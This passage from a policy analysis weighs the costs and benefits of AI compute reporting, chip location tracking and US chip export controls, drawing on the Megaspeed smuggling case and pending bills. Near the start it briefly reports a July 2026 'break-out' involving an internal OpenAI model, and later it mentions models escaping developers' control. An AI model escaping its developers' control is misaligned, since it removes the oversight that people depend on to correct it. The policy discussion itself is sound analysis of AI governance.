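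Economic statistics would gain little as well. The Defense Production Act generally forbids publishing company filings, so BIS could publish only combined figures. With 15 companies or fewer, even a combined figure can reveal a lot about the largest. Analysts also have public estimates of model size. BIS cited one, by the research group Epoch AI, as evidence that its limit exceeded all or virtually all models in use in September 2024.

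The best-documented recent filing concerned the July 2026 break-out. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it, and that the AI Act allows European regulators to share such information with American ones. This shows that a company filed a report, but not that a regulator used it to prevent any harm. Even if one had, the strict version of the test excludes such incidents.

The benefit of reporting has not been measured, but an analyst can work out how large it would have to be to cover the cost. At $3 million a year, reporting would break even if it had a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of preventing $300 million of damage from a stolen model. The no-regrets test allows averaging over ordinary accidents within one future and only rules out averaging across the futures on the list. Those odds do not seem far-fetched, since leading models are so valuable to thieves, but they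 are a guess about how well officials would respond, and a sceptic could reasonably put them at one in ten thousand.

### When the limit goes out of date

A fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to danger as technology improves. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation to the proposal's reliance on computing thresholds. If algorithms keep improving tenfold each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need only 10²⁴ in 2026, and a rule with a limit of 10²⁶ would miss it.

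The July break-out may already be an example. LawAI notes that it is unclear from public information whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible was above or below California's limit. LawAI also expects models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to surpass today's best models soon.

Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem. As the price of 10²⁶ operations falls, more companies will be able to use that many to train a model, including companies whose models are quite ordinary by then. If 1,000 companies each spent 330 hours a year on filings, they would pay $66 million in total, and officials would have to search far more paperwork to find anything important.

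The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these problems. It would require officials to review the limits at least every two years but allow them only to raise them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the limits should cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But if smaller models became dangerous, officials could not lower the limit without a new law. The European Commission can change its limit in either direction without new legislation.

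LawAI proposes tying the duty to report incidents to the developer instead of the model. A company that had trained one very large model would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including small ones and those still in training. This would cover leading developers' more efficient models, but not a new company that had never trained a model above the compute limit. The AI Incident Reporting Act could cover such a company because the Act's limits may depend on what a model can do.

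But a developer can estimate the number of operations while planning a training run, and cannot be sure what the model can do until it has been trained and tested. This makes a compute threshold the more practical trigger for advance notice. Incidents come later, so regulators can base incident reporting on the developer's identity or the model's abilities.

Reporting can still pass the no-regrets test if its limit is outdated. If very few companies cross the limit, the rule does little good but also costs little. The loss grows when many companies cross it and officials learn nothing new from their filings. Requiring reports only from companies that spend above a minimum amount on AI, as the FRONTIER Act does for its heavier duties, would reduce that loss.

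### Leaks, unread filings and new duties

A complete set of filings would be valuable to a thief because it would show where the largest clusters are, which companies hold the best models and how they guard them. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. By the same break-even calculation, a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a leak that causes $300 million of damage would cancel the benefit of preventing an equally large theft.

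Fist and colleagues argue that concerns about commercial secrecy are manageable, since leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of each other's general technical methods. This is reasonable for training methods, the subject they were discussing, but it doesn't cover the details of a company's security, which are useful to a thief because outsiders don't know them. They also accept that some sensitive information should go only to the government, and that important breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication.

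Lawmakers can reduce the risk by requiring less information. Officials need a company's name, contacts and training plans to keep a useful register, but they may not need a description of its security measures. If they do, they could read it at the company's premises and leave it there. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports and risk summaries to officials with a specific need to know. The AI Incident Reporting Act, by contrast, would require the Commerce Department to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about reports of imminent or continuing serious harm. That makes it more likely that someone with power will act on a warning, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the information.

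Officials may also fail to read what they collect. Fist and colleagues say the US government lacks institutions with the resources to keep up with automated AI research. The 2024 proposal partly guarded against neglect because BIS staff would have had to write questions for each company and check the answers. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review every report from a developer. But its fees are meant to cover registration, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the work.

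A report alone may not tell the state enough. The initial description can be short, and SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to order a technical investigation or require a follow-up report. LawAI therefore recommends giving the state power to demand records, question witnesses and examine the systems involved. This would make the reports more useful, but also more expensive for companies.

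That supports a final objection, which is that light duties tend to become heavy. BIS's list of question topics was a minimum, so officials could have added others. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department add kinds of reportable incident by regulation. California officials have been asked by executive order to recommend a wider definition. LawAI suggests adding near misses and quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk.

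Reporting requirements do not inevitably expand. The 2023 federal order lasted less than fifteen months. New duties may also bring benefits that justify their cost. But supporting a register because it costs $3 million a year does not mean supporting audits, investigations and licences. Congress could make that clear by setting an expiry date and requiring a separate estimate of costs and benefits for each new duty.

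### Reporting in the eight futures

A narrow design, in which a few very large developers register their contacts, give notice of their largest training runs and clusters, and report thefts, has the best chance of passing. Passing is hardest for it in the four futures where alignment is easy.

| Future with easy alignment | What reporting is still good for | What could make it lose money |
|---|---|---|
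| Calm relations, compute still a bottleneck | Responding to theft and misuse | Officials do not use the filings |
| Hostile relations, compute still a bottleneck | The same, plus military planning and warning of espionage | A rival steals the filings |
| Calm relations, compute no longer a bottleneck | Little, since many capable models fall below the limit | Many ordinary companies have to file |
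| Hostile relations, compute no longer a bottleneck | Little, except for thefts from the companies that still report | A rival steals the filings, or many ordinary companies have to file |

Relations with China matter less for compute reporting than for policies meant to weaken a rival. The 2024 proposal applied to American companies and residents, and to anyone in the United States. It would not have taken chips away from Chinese companies or given China much reason to retaliate. The national and global results should therefore be similar.

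In the four futures where alignment is hard, compute reporting could also help check an international agreement. But a badly designed rule could make misalignment more dangerous. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover only the risk assessments that a developer chooses to carry out. LawAI warns that a company can limit what the state learns by examining its models less thoroughly. A rule that encourages this could leave companies less prepared for a model that escapes their control. Regulators can reduce that incentive by specifying a minimum set of tests.

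Present evidence does not show that even the narrow rule is no-regrets. If its filings never helped anyone, the rule would lose about $3 million a year, so the low end of its range is below zero. It is low-regrets in the low-cost sense, as long as the filings contain little that would do harm if leaked. A detailed archive of companies' security measures would not qualify, because a single theft could cost a hundred times as much as a year of paperwork.

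The narrow rule would become no-regrets if officials could show that it saved at least $3 million a year through uses unrelated to misalignment, and that it would still break even once compute stopped being a bottleneck. They could gather that evidence by recording each time a filing changed what they did, such as letting them send a warning earlier or skip a survey. If compute stopped being a bottleneck, they would probably soon record few such cases. A rule that expired unless Congress renewed it would then stop costing money, but the years before it expired would still count as a loss unless its earlier benefits had covered their cost.

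## Does chip tracking pass?

Compute reporting covers a few companies with very large clusters. It would not track chips that a distributor sells to a reseller who ships them abroad. Governments could trace those chips with a registry of sales and owners, or by checking where each chip is. Either would cost little to run compared with the price of the chips. But most of the benefit would come from enforcing export controls, so someone who thinks those controls are not worth enforcing would see little benefit in tracking.

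### A registry of owners

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but often don't sell them directly to the companies that will use them. Tavenner reports that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

A chip registry would work much like a car registry. The designer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later seller would report the new owner and the delivery address. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, officials could see who had last reported holding it. CNAS argues that BIS could require these reports under its existing powers, without a new law.

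Paperwork would be the main cost. Suppose companies export 10,000 batches of chips a year, each batch changes hands four times, and each change requires a report that takes half an hour at $200 an hour. The reports would cost $4 million a year. Ten officials to run the register and investigate discrepancies would add $2 million, at the salaries assumed for compute reporting.

The registry would contain only what sellers chose to report, so officials would have to compare some of the entries with the chips themselves.

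### Timing a signal

A ping-based check makes that comparison from a distance, by timing the chip's reply to a trusted server. If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t / 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. It can travel about 2,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

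Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km of the server. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore at its closest point, so the chip isn't there. The check doesn't show which building the chip is in, or even that it is in Malaysia.

Cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the formula allows. To get a better estimate, operators can time signals between servers whose locations they know and calculate how far signals on that part of the internet normally travel in a given time. They can then draw a smaller circle, sized so that it would have contained the target server in about 95% of those trial measurements. Using several servers narrows the area further, to where their circles overlap.

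A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow or missing reply is poor evidence that it is far away, because the network may be congested or a firewall may have blocked the signal. Suppose a million exported chips are subject to checks, smugglers have taken 20,000 of them, and 2% of the rest fail a check for innocent reasons. Officials would receive about 40,000 alerts, roughly half of them false, and someone would have to visit data centres to find out which.

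Well-resourced adversaries can defeat location checks, but IAPS argues that a check can still be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive, much as a bicycle lock is useful even though some thieves can cut it.

### Ten million scenarios

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of tracking methods: visits by inspectors, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. CSET's researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and pings met all four criteria.

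To compare those two, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that visits never found more chips per dollar than pings. Pinging another chip costs very little once the servers are running, while checking another data centre in person requires another trip. CSET still recommends a small number of visits alongside the pings.

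When a result holds in every scenario, people who disagree about the scale of smuggling can still agree that pings are better value, as long as they trust the model. The no-regrets test is useful for the same reason. But the simulation only compared one way of finding chips with another, so without a comparison to leaving them alone, it can't show that tracking is no-regrets.

CSET is more guarded overall. It expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that serious shortcomings, including limited accuracy, reduce the checks' net value and that policymakers have given these shortcomings too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's accuracy figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to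 tell neighbouring data centres apart. Central Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are closer together than that, so a check there might not even show which country a chip is in.

### The million-dollar estimate

An earlier forecast was much more optimistic about cost. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It favoured timing signals over satellite positioning because the results, though much less precise, are harder to fake.

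The estimate may be reasonable for the software. Two engineers on $250,000 a year each would use up the whole sum in two years, so it can't also cover much of the other work that tracking requires. Owners have to let the signals through their firewalls and keep the system working, and independent experts have to look for security flaws. Officials also have to investigate alerts, which could easily be the largest cost. If the 40,000 alerts in the example came from 500 data centres and visiting each centre once cost $20,000, the visits alone would cost $10 million.

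Engineers' forecasts of energy savings in Michigan were wrong partly because they left out this kind of trouble. A more cautious working assumption is that location checks cost $20 million a year, half for visits and half for everything else. The conclusions below would be much the same at $10 million or $40 million.

### How many chips go missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 466,000 AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Many were more powerful than Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, and together they would have the computing power of 660,000 H100s. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

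The researchers estimated the number in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, they worked out roughly how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China, where the trade is legal, and how many chips each one sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The ranges overlap heavily, which is some reassurance that neither figure is wildly wrong.

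Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Suppose 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents actually reached China. The total smuggled would be just under 190,000 if those were 80% of it, but 1.5 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the total.

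Other estimates are lower but compatible. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together. These estimates are not fully independent of Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from Grunewald and Fist.

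*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a paper for C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, uses Chinese government records and Asian trade data to trace some of the routes. These routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### Megaspeed

In late 2026, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, became the center of a political scandal over chip smuggling. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether the company broke export controls, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the affair has exposed divisions within the Trump administration.

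McGuire recounts Megaspeed's history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. In October 2023, the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. About three weeks later, a newly formed Singaporean company took over Megaspeed, and four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later borrowed money to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

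Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion. They may not all have gone to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites another Bloomberg finding that the imports continued, and McGuire reports that they came from other Nvidia customers.

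Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also promises to cooperate with investigators and concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

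A registry could have alerted officials to the change of ownership in 2023 and the purchases from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. Regular location checks could have shown much earlier whether 50,000 chips had left their data centres. Neither would have shown who was using the chips that stayed. Megaspeed's first big customer was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until the new restrictions of November 2026.

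The two methods also depend on each other. A location check can't flag a chip as missing unless someone knows where it should be. CSET therefore recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, however many times the chip changes hands, which would in practice be a registry.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose the mechanism from a list that includes pings and periodic audits of the buyer's premises.

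Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, thinks a year is too long and that inspectors should arrive at random, as they do at nuclear sites. CSET suggests starting more gently by letting companies use any method that meets its four criteria, then making the best methods compulsory after a trial period.

The Chip Security Act could soon become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes almost every year to set military policy. Senators have been considering including it and two other chip-security bills. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) lists what the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had put in their versions by mid-October. In November, Rehman expected the final text in December.

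The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association and other industry groups also called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation, in a letter quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

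Nvidia belongs to the association, but its staff apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says they told him they could certainly build such a system, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

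Nvidia largely settled the matter on 30 November, three days before the Senate hearing, when it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software combines server data with signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be. Customers can then show the results to BIS in an audit.

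The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each had the computing power of five H100s, together they would make up little more than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a cloud company that refuses. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's newer chips, the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from older generations, as did nearly all of those smuggled in 2024.

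The announcement also changes the baseline, because if Nvidia follows through, the Chip Security Act would get credit only for what it added, such as covering other chip designers and other types of buyers. The Act could also put someone more independent in charge of tracking. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chip seller has a conflict of interest when it checks on its own customers.

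### Uses that don't depend on export controls

Suppose for a moment that no export controls existed. Anyone could ship any chip anywhere, and only a thief would need to hide one.

Tracking would still help owners recover stolen chips. rebuilding.tech's *conditional export controls on ai chips*, a 2025 policy proposal, values 1,700 leading chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, location checks costing $20 million a year would have to recover or prevent the theft of 800 chips a year to break even, and a $6 million registry would have to do the same for 240. Those numbers are not enormous for such valuable and portable goods, but most of these chips sit in guarded data centres, and there is no good count of how many are stolen.

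Lenders might benefit too. Whoever financed Megaspeed's purchases would presumably want to know whether 50,000 of the chips were missing. But a lender can make tracking a condition of the loan, and an owner worried about theft can install it voluntarily. Only tracking that lenders and owners would not have arranged themselves should count as a benefit of a government requirement.

Better fleet management is the weakest of the claimed benefits. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, argues that a location check would intrude very little because chip operators already monitor the power use and temperature of every chip. But a company that monitors its chips this closely will rarely need an outside server to find out which city they are in.

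Nvidia began offering Fleet Intelligence in 2025, before making it compulsory for anyone. If tracking paid for itself, many owners should have adopted it by choice. The modest number of chips covered suggests that owners did not value it highly, but this is weak evidence because the software is new and doesn't work fully on older chips.

### Easier licences and smuggled chips

Tracking is much more useful when export controls are in force, partly because it could make licences easier to get. BIS once offered large data centre operators a general permission if they could verify that their chips had stayed in the intended country, and it named signal timing as an acceptable method. The rule behind that offer has ended, but a similar offer could return. Since November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If tracking let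 a buyer of 10,000 chips start work a month sooner, the chips would earn about $14 million in extra rent at $2 per chip per hour, before electricity and other running costs. The gains from two such buyers a year could cover most or all of the cost of location checks.

That benefit exists only because the controls cause the delay. If the United States dropped the controls, all the buyers would receive their chips sooner without tracking.

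The largest potential benefit is keeping chips from people the controls are meant to exclude. Let n be the number of chips that tracking keeps from them each year and v the benefit of keeping one out, leaving aside any danger from misaligned AI. Enforcement is then worth n × v. Suppose tracking stopped 20,000 chips a year, about 7% of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. A $20 million scheme would cover its cost if v were $1,000, a small fraction of a chip's price.

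But if v is zero, the scheme loses its whole cost however many smugglers it catches. If v is negative, because the controls do more harm than good, catching more smugglers increases the loss, since smuggling would be undoing some of that harm. Someone's view of location checks therefore depends mostly on their view of export controls.

The size of n is also uncertain. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra trouble and expense would deter. Leads are useful only if someone follows them up, and Feldgoise has described staff shortages at BIS.

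### Distrust, security and China

The assumed $20 million for running the checks leaves out the cost that worries Nvidia most. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees complaints about hidden "back doors" and tracking as one problem, a loss of trust among foreign customers that could reduce its market share. If American chipmakers earned $50 billion a year in profit on foreign sales, losing 1% of it would cost them $500 million, 25 times as much as the checks. Globally, part of that loss would be another chipmaker's gain, but buyers who settled for inferior chips would still be worse off.

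Buyers had few good alternatives to Nvidia in 2026, so most would probably accept tracking. That may change as Chinese and other chips improve. Nvidia's decision to impose tracking suggests that it now considers the loss bearable, but it decided during a scandal and with legislation pending, so it may have acted only because it feared something worse.

Letting outside servers contact a chip gives attackers a new target. The same software would run in data centres worldwide, so one flaw could affect many of them at once. Leaked location records would also show where large clusters are, though many are easy to find anyway. Critics have compared the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American design with a built-in way for the government to listen to encrypted calls.

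The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill doesn't require a way to shut chips down remotely, and that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This reply addresses concerns about government surveillance better than concerns about a software flaw. A foreign buyer may also wonder whether a later law will require more, since US chip rules have changed several times since 2022.

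The Chinese government opposes location checks too, and it has shown that it will turn down American chips. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington lifted its own ban on the chip in July 2025. If mandatory tracking persuaded Beijing to discourage American chips altogether, Nvidia would lose any legal sales it still had in China, and Chinese chipmakers would gain customers. A registry should cause less alarm because it puts no new software on the chip.

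### Tracking in the eight futures

In the four futures where alignment is easy, the two forms of tracking do rather differently.

| Future with easy alignment | Registry | Location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm relations, compute still a bottleneck | Small gain or loss, depending on thefts | Probable loss, since there may be no controls left to enforce |
| Hostile relations, compute still a bottleneck | Gain, if keeping chips from a rival is worthwhile | Largest possible gain, but also the strongest reaction from China and wary buyers |
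| Calm relations, compute no longer a bottleneck | Small loss | Probable loss |
| Hostile relations, compute no longer a bottleneck | Small loss | Probable loss, since even a little smuggling could supply enough chips for a powerful model |

If China learns to make enough advanced chips of its own, every entry for hostile relations gets worse, because an American system would track a shrinking share of advanced chips.

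If alignment is hard, tracking could also help verify an agreement to limit large training runs. But China would be very unlikely to accept a system that Washington designed to catch Chinese smugglers. If tracking pushes Chinese companies towards chips that no foreign inspector can trace, it could make an agreement harder to verify.

On present evidence, neither form of tracking is no-regrets. A registry would waste at most about $6 million a year if it never helped anyone and its records stayed secure, so it is low-regrets in the low-cost sense. Compulsory location checks would also be low-regrets if they cost only $20 million, but they could reduce foreign sales by many times that amount, and nobody has measured this loss. For someone who expects alignment to be easy and doubts the value of export controls, the checks are not worth their cost.

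A voluntary version avoids much of this problem. If BIS offered quicker licences to buyers who accepted location checks, those who distrusted the software could wait for an ordinary licence, and the rest would join only if they expected to gain. The scheme would catch fewer smugglers, who are unlikely to volunteer, but officials could focus their visits on buyers who declined.

Nvidia's requirement should soon provide better figures. If the company published how many chips fail a check for innocent reasons, what its customers spend on compliance, and whether foreign orders fall, Congress could replace most of the guesses above with measurements before extending the checks to every exported chip.

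## Do export controls on AI chips pass?

Chip tracking has little value unless export controls are worth enforcing. The controls have much bigger effects than a reporting rule or a registry. Supporters credit them for the American lead in AI, while a single licence requirement in 2025 cost Nvidia billions of dollars within weeks.

### Four years of changing rules

The US government has tightened its controls on AI chips several times since 2022, but it has also relaxed them.

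| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, and controls on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences for advanced chips worldwide; BIS announces in May that it will drop the rule |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier rules; Washington lifts its ban in July |
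| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence requirements for chips going to data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries |

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay opposing the controls, calls the first package sweeping and unilateral. The package also applied to non-American companies, which drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will.

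In December 2025, President Trump announced the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The chip dates from 2024 and was one generation behind Nvidia's best at the time of the announcement. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains the main conditions. A company's shipments of a product to China may total no more than half the volume it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the company must certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. The institute estimated that up to a million chips could qualify. Together they would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips that China could make in 2026.

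Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia halted production in early March while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, and announced a restart later that month. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide each case separately, so the rule is not a complete ban. It exempts the recommendation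 systems of online shops and social media companies.

The same rule requires the new licences for exports to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, but exempts American buyers that meet certain reporting requirements. It also makes it harder for Chinese front companies to order AI chips from manufacturers such as TSMC. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule as well, but the government never enforced that rule, so removing it has no real cost or benefit.

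The text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for what most people call artificial intelligence, following an executive order on terminology. The rule covers ordinary AI chips, and the wording does not mean anyone has built a superintelligent system.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments. Companies could therefore object to its costs only after it took effect.

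### Two bills in the defence package

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Nvidia and its competitors for at least 18 months from selling chips to China that are as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The administration does not currently allow Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly prevent a change of policy.

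The MATCH Act would require controls on selling China any deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machine, a type of machine used to make chips. Chinese factories can still import some of these machines. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. ASML and other foreign suppliers would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

By 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill that is meant to include both Acts and the Chip Security Act, and negotiators had not published its final text. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. McGuire expects them to pass by the end of the year.

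### How a tenfold advantage becomes an eight-month lead

Fist and colleagues attribute America's tenfold advantage in computing power to the chip controls, and its eight-month lead in models to that advantage. A simple formula shows how the two figures could be connected. If American developers have A times as much computing power, and Chinese developers' effective computing power grows g-fold each year, China will reach today's American level in

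T = log A / log g

years. Suppose Chinese developers have two and a half times as many chips each year, and better algorithms make each chip ten times as productive. Then g is 25, and closing a tenfold gap takes 8.6 months. That is close to the estimated lead, but partly by luck, because the formula ignores differences in skill, copying and theft.

By the same formula, a hundredfold advantage would give a lead of about 17 months, so multiplying the advantage by ten adds less than nine months. Much tighter controls could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold, and Fist and colleagues also expect them to add several months. They think the lead could exceed two years, but only if the United States also protected its models from theft and stopped Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones.

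The controls should get credit only for the part of the lead they caused. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls. If the American advantage would have been threefold anyway, the formula gives a lead of about four months, so the controls added four or five months.

Export controls on AI chips could have added more to the US lead if China had not found other ways to get computing power. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, largely because of controls on chipmaking equipment. China narrows the gap by buying approved chips, smuggling others, ordering through front companies and renting chips abroad. The White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The November rule should make it harder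 to rent chips and use front companies, so the baseline now includes some of the benefit that Fist and colleagues expected from tighter controls.

### What a lead is worth if alignment is easy

A lead of a few months gives defenders time to prepare for dangers that exist even if every model obeys its owner, such as cyberattacks and broken encryption. Fist and colleagues wrote in August that Chinese organisations would probably have widespread access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. They thought this left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences, particularly against cyberattacks. On 2 December, the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put existing systems at risk.

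The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its new rule on military and intelligence grounds, arguing that China could use advanced AI to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. The Cairo Review essay replies that the companies developing China's best models are civilian businesses with few or no military links. The essay also argues that it is implausible that a Chinese military contractor would send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad.

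That is a reasonable objection to the claim that Chinese forces would rent the chips themselves. But a civilian company could train a model abroad, bring it home and later let the military use it, so the controls can have military value even if Chinese forces never rent a chip. How much value they have depends on whether months of delay would affect a real conflict, and neither BIS nor the essay estimates it.

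A country that expects calm relations would gain much less from such a delay. It would still benefit from slowing Chinese criminals or spies, but it could also protect itself by fixing its own software, without giving up sales to China.

### The computing power lost for each H200

American companies can't get enough AI chips, which gives them another reason to oppose chip sales to China. The Institute for Progress calculated how much computing power they could lose when Nvidia makes H200s for China.

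AI chips need very fast memory, which manufacturers build in stacks. In March 2026, the three main suppliers had already sold all they could make that year. An H200 needs six stacks, while Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight of the same type. The memory for 100,000 H200s could therefore supply

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s.

Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, so 75,000 B200s have the power of about 170,000 H200s. American customers could lose about 1.7 units of processing power for every unit that China gains.

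The institute treats this as an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output. If they can, some H200s can be made without reducing the supply to American customers. But other inputs were scarce too. Demand for TSMC's most advanced production capacity was about three times the supply. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its next generation, Vera Rubin, to meet American demand, which is good evidence that the two compete for the same resources.

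The argument is weaker for H200s that Nvidia has already made. The company had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and demand had moved to newer chips. Recorded sales of the H200 and the older H100 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Selling surplus chips to China reduces the computing power available to American users only if one of them would have bought those chips at the same price. Public information doesn't show whether anyone would have, because large customers negotiate prices privately. Fist and colleagues wrote that every chip sold to China leaves fewer for American organisations, but the institute's own earlier report had found only weak evidence of this for existing stock.

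The 1.7 figure also depends on limiting China to an older chip. If Nvidia could sell B200s to China, it would not need to put scarce memory into H200s, and total computing power would not fall. During a shortage, each B200 sent to China would still leave one fewer for other customers, but the number worldwide would stay the same. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against making new H200s for China, but a weaker one against selling chips to China in general.

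A ban on making these chips might add little to the present rules. Exporters must already certify that they won't divert manufacturing capacity from American users, and Nvidia has stopped licensed sales. A ban would help only if Nvidia resumed production and officials approved sales that diverted capacity.

### Lost sales and research money

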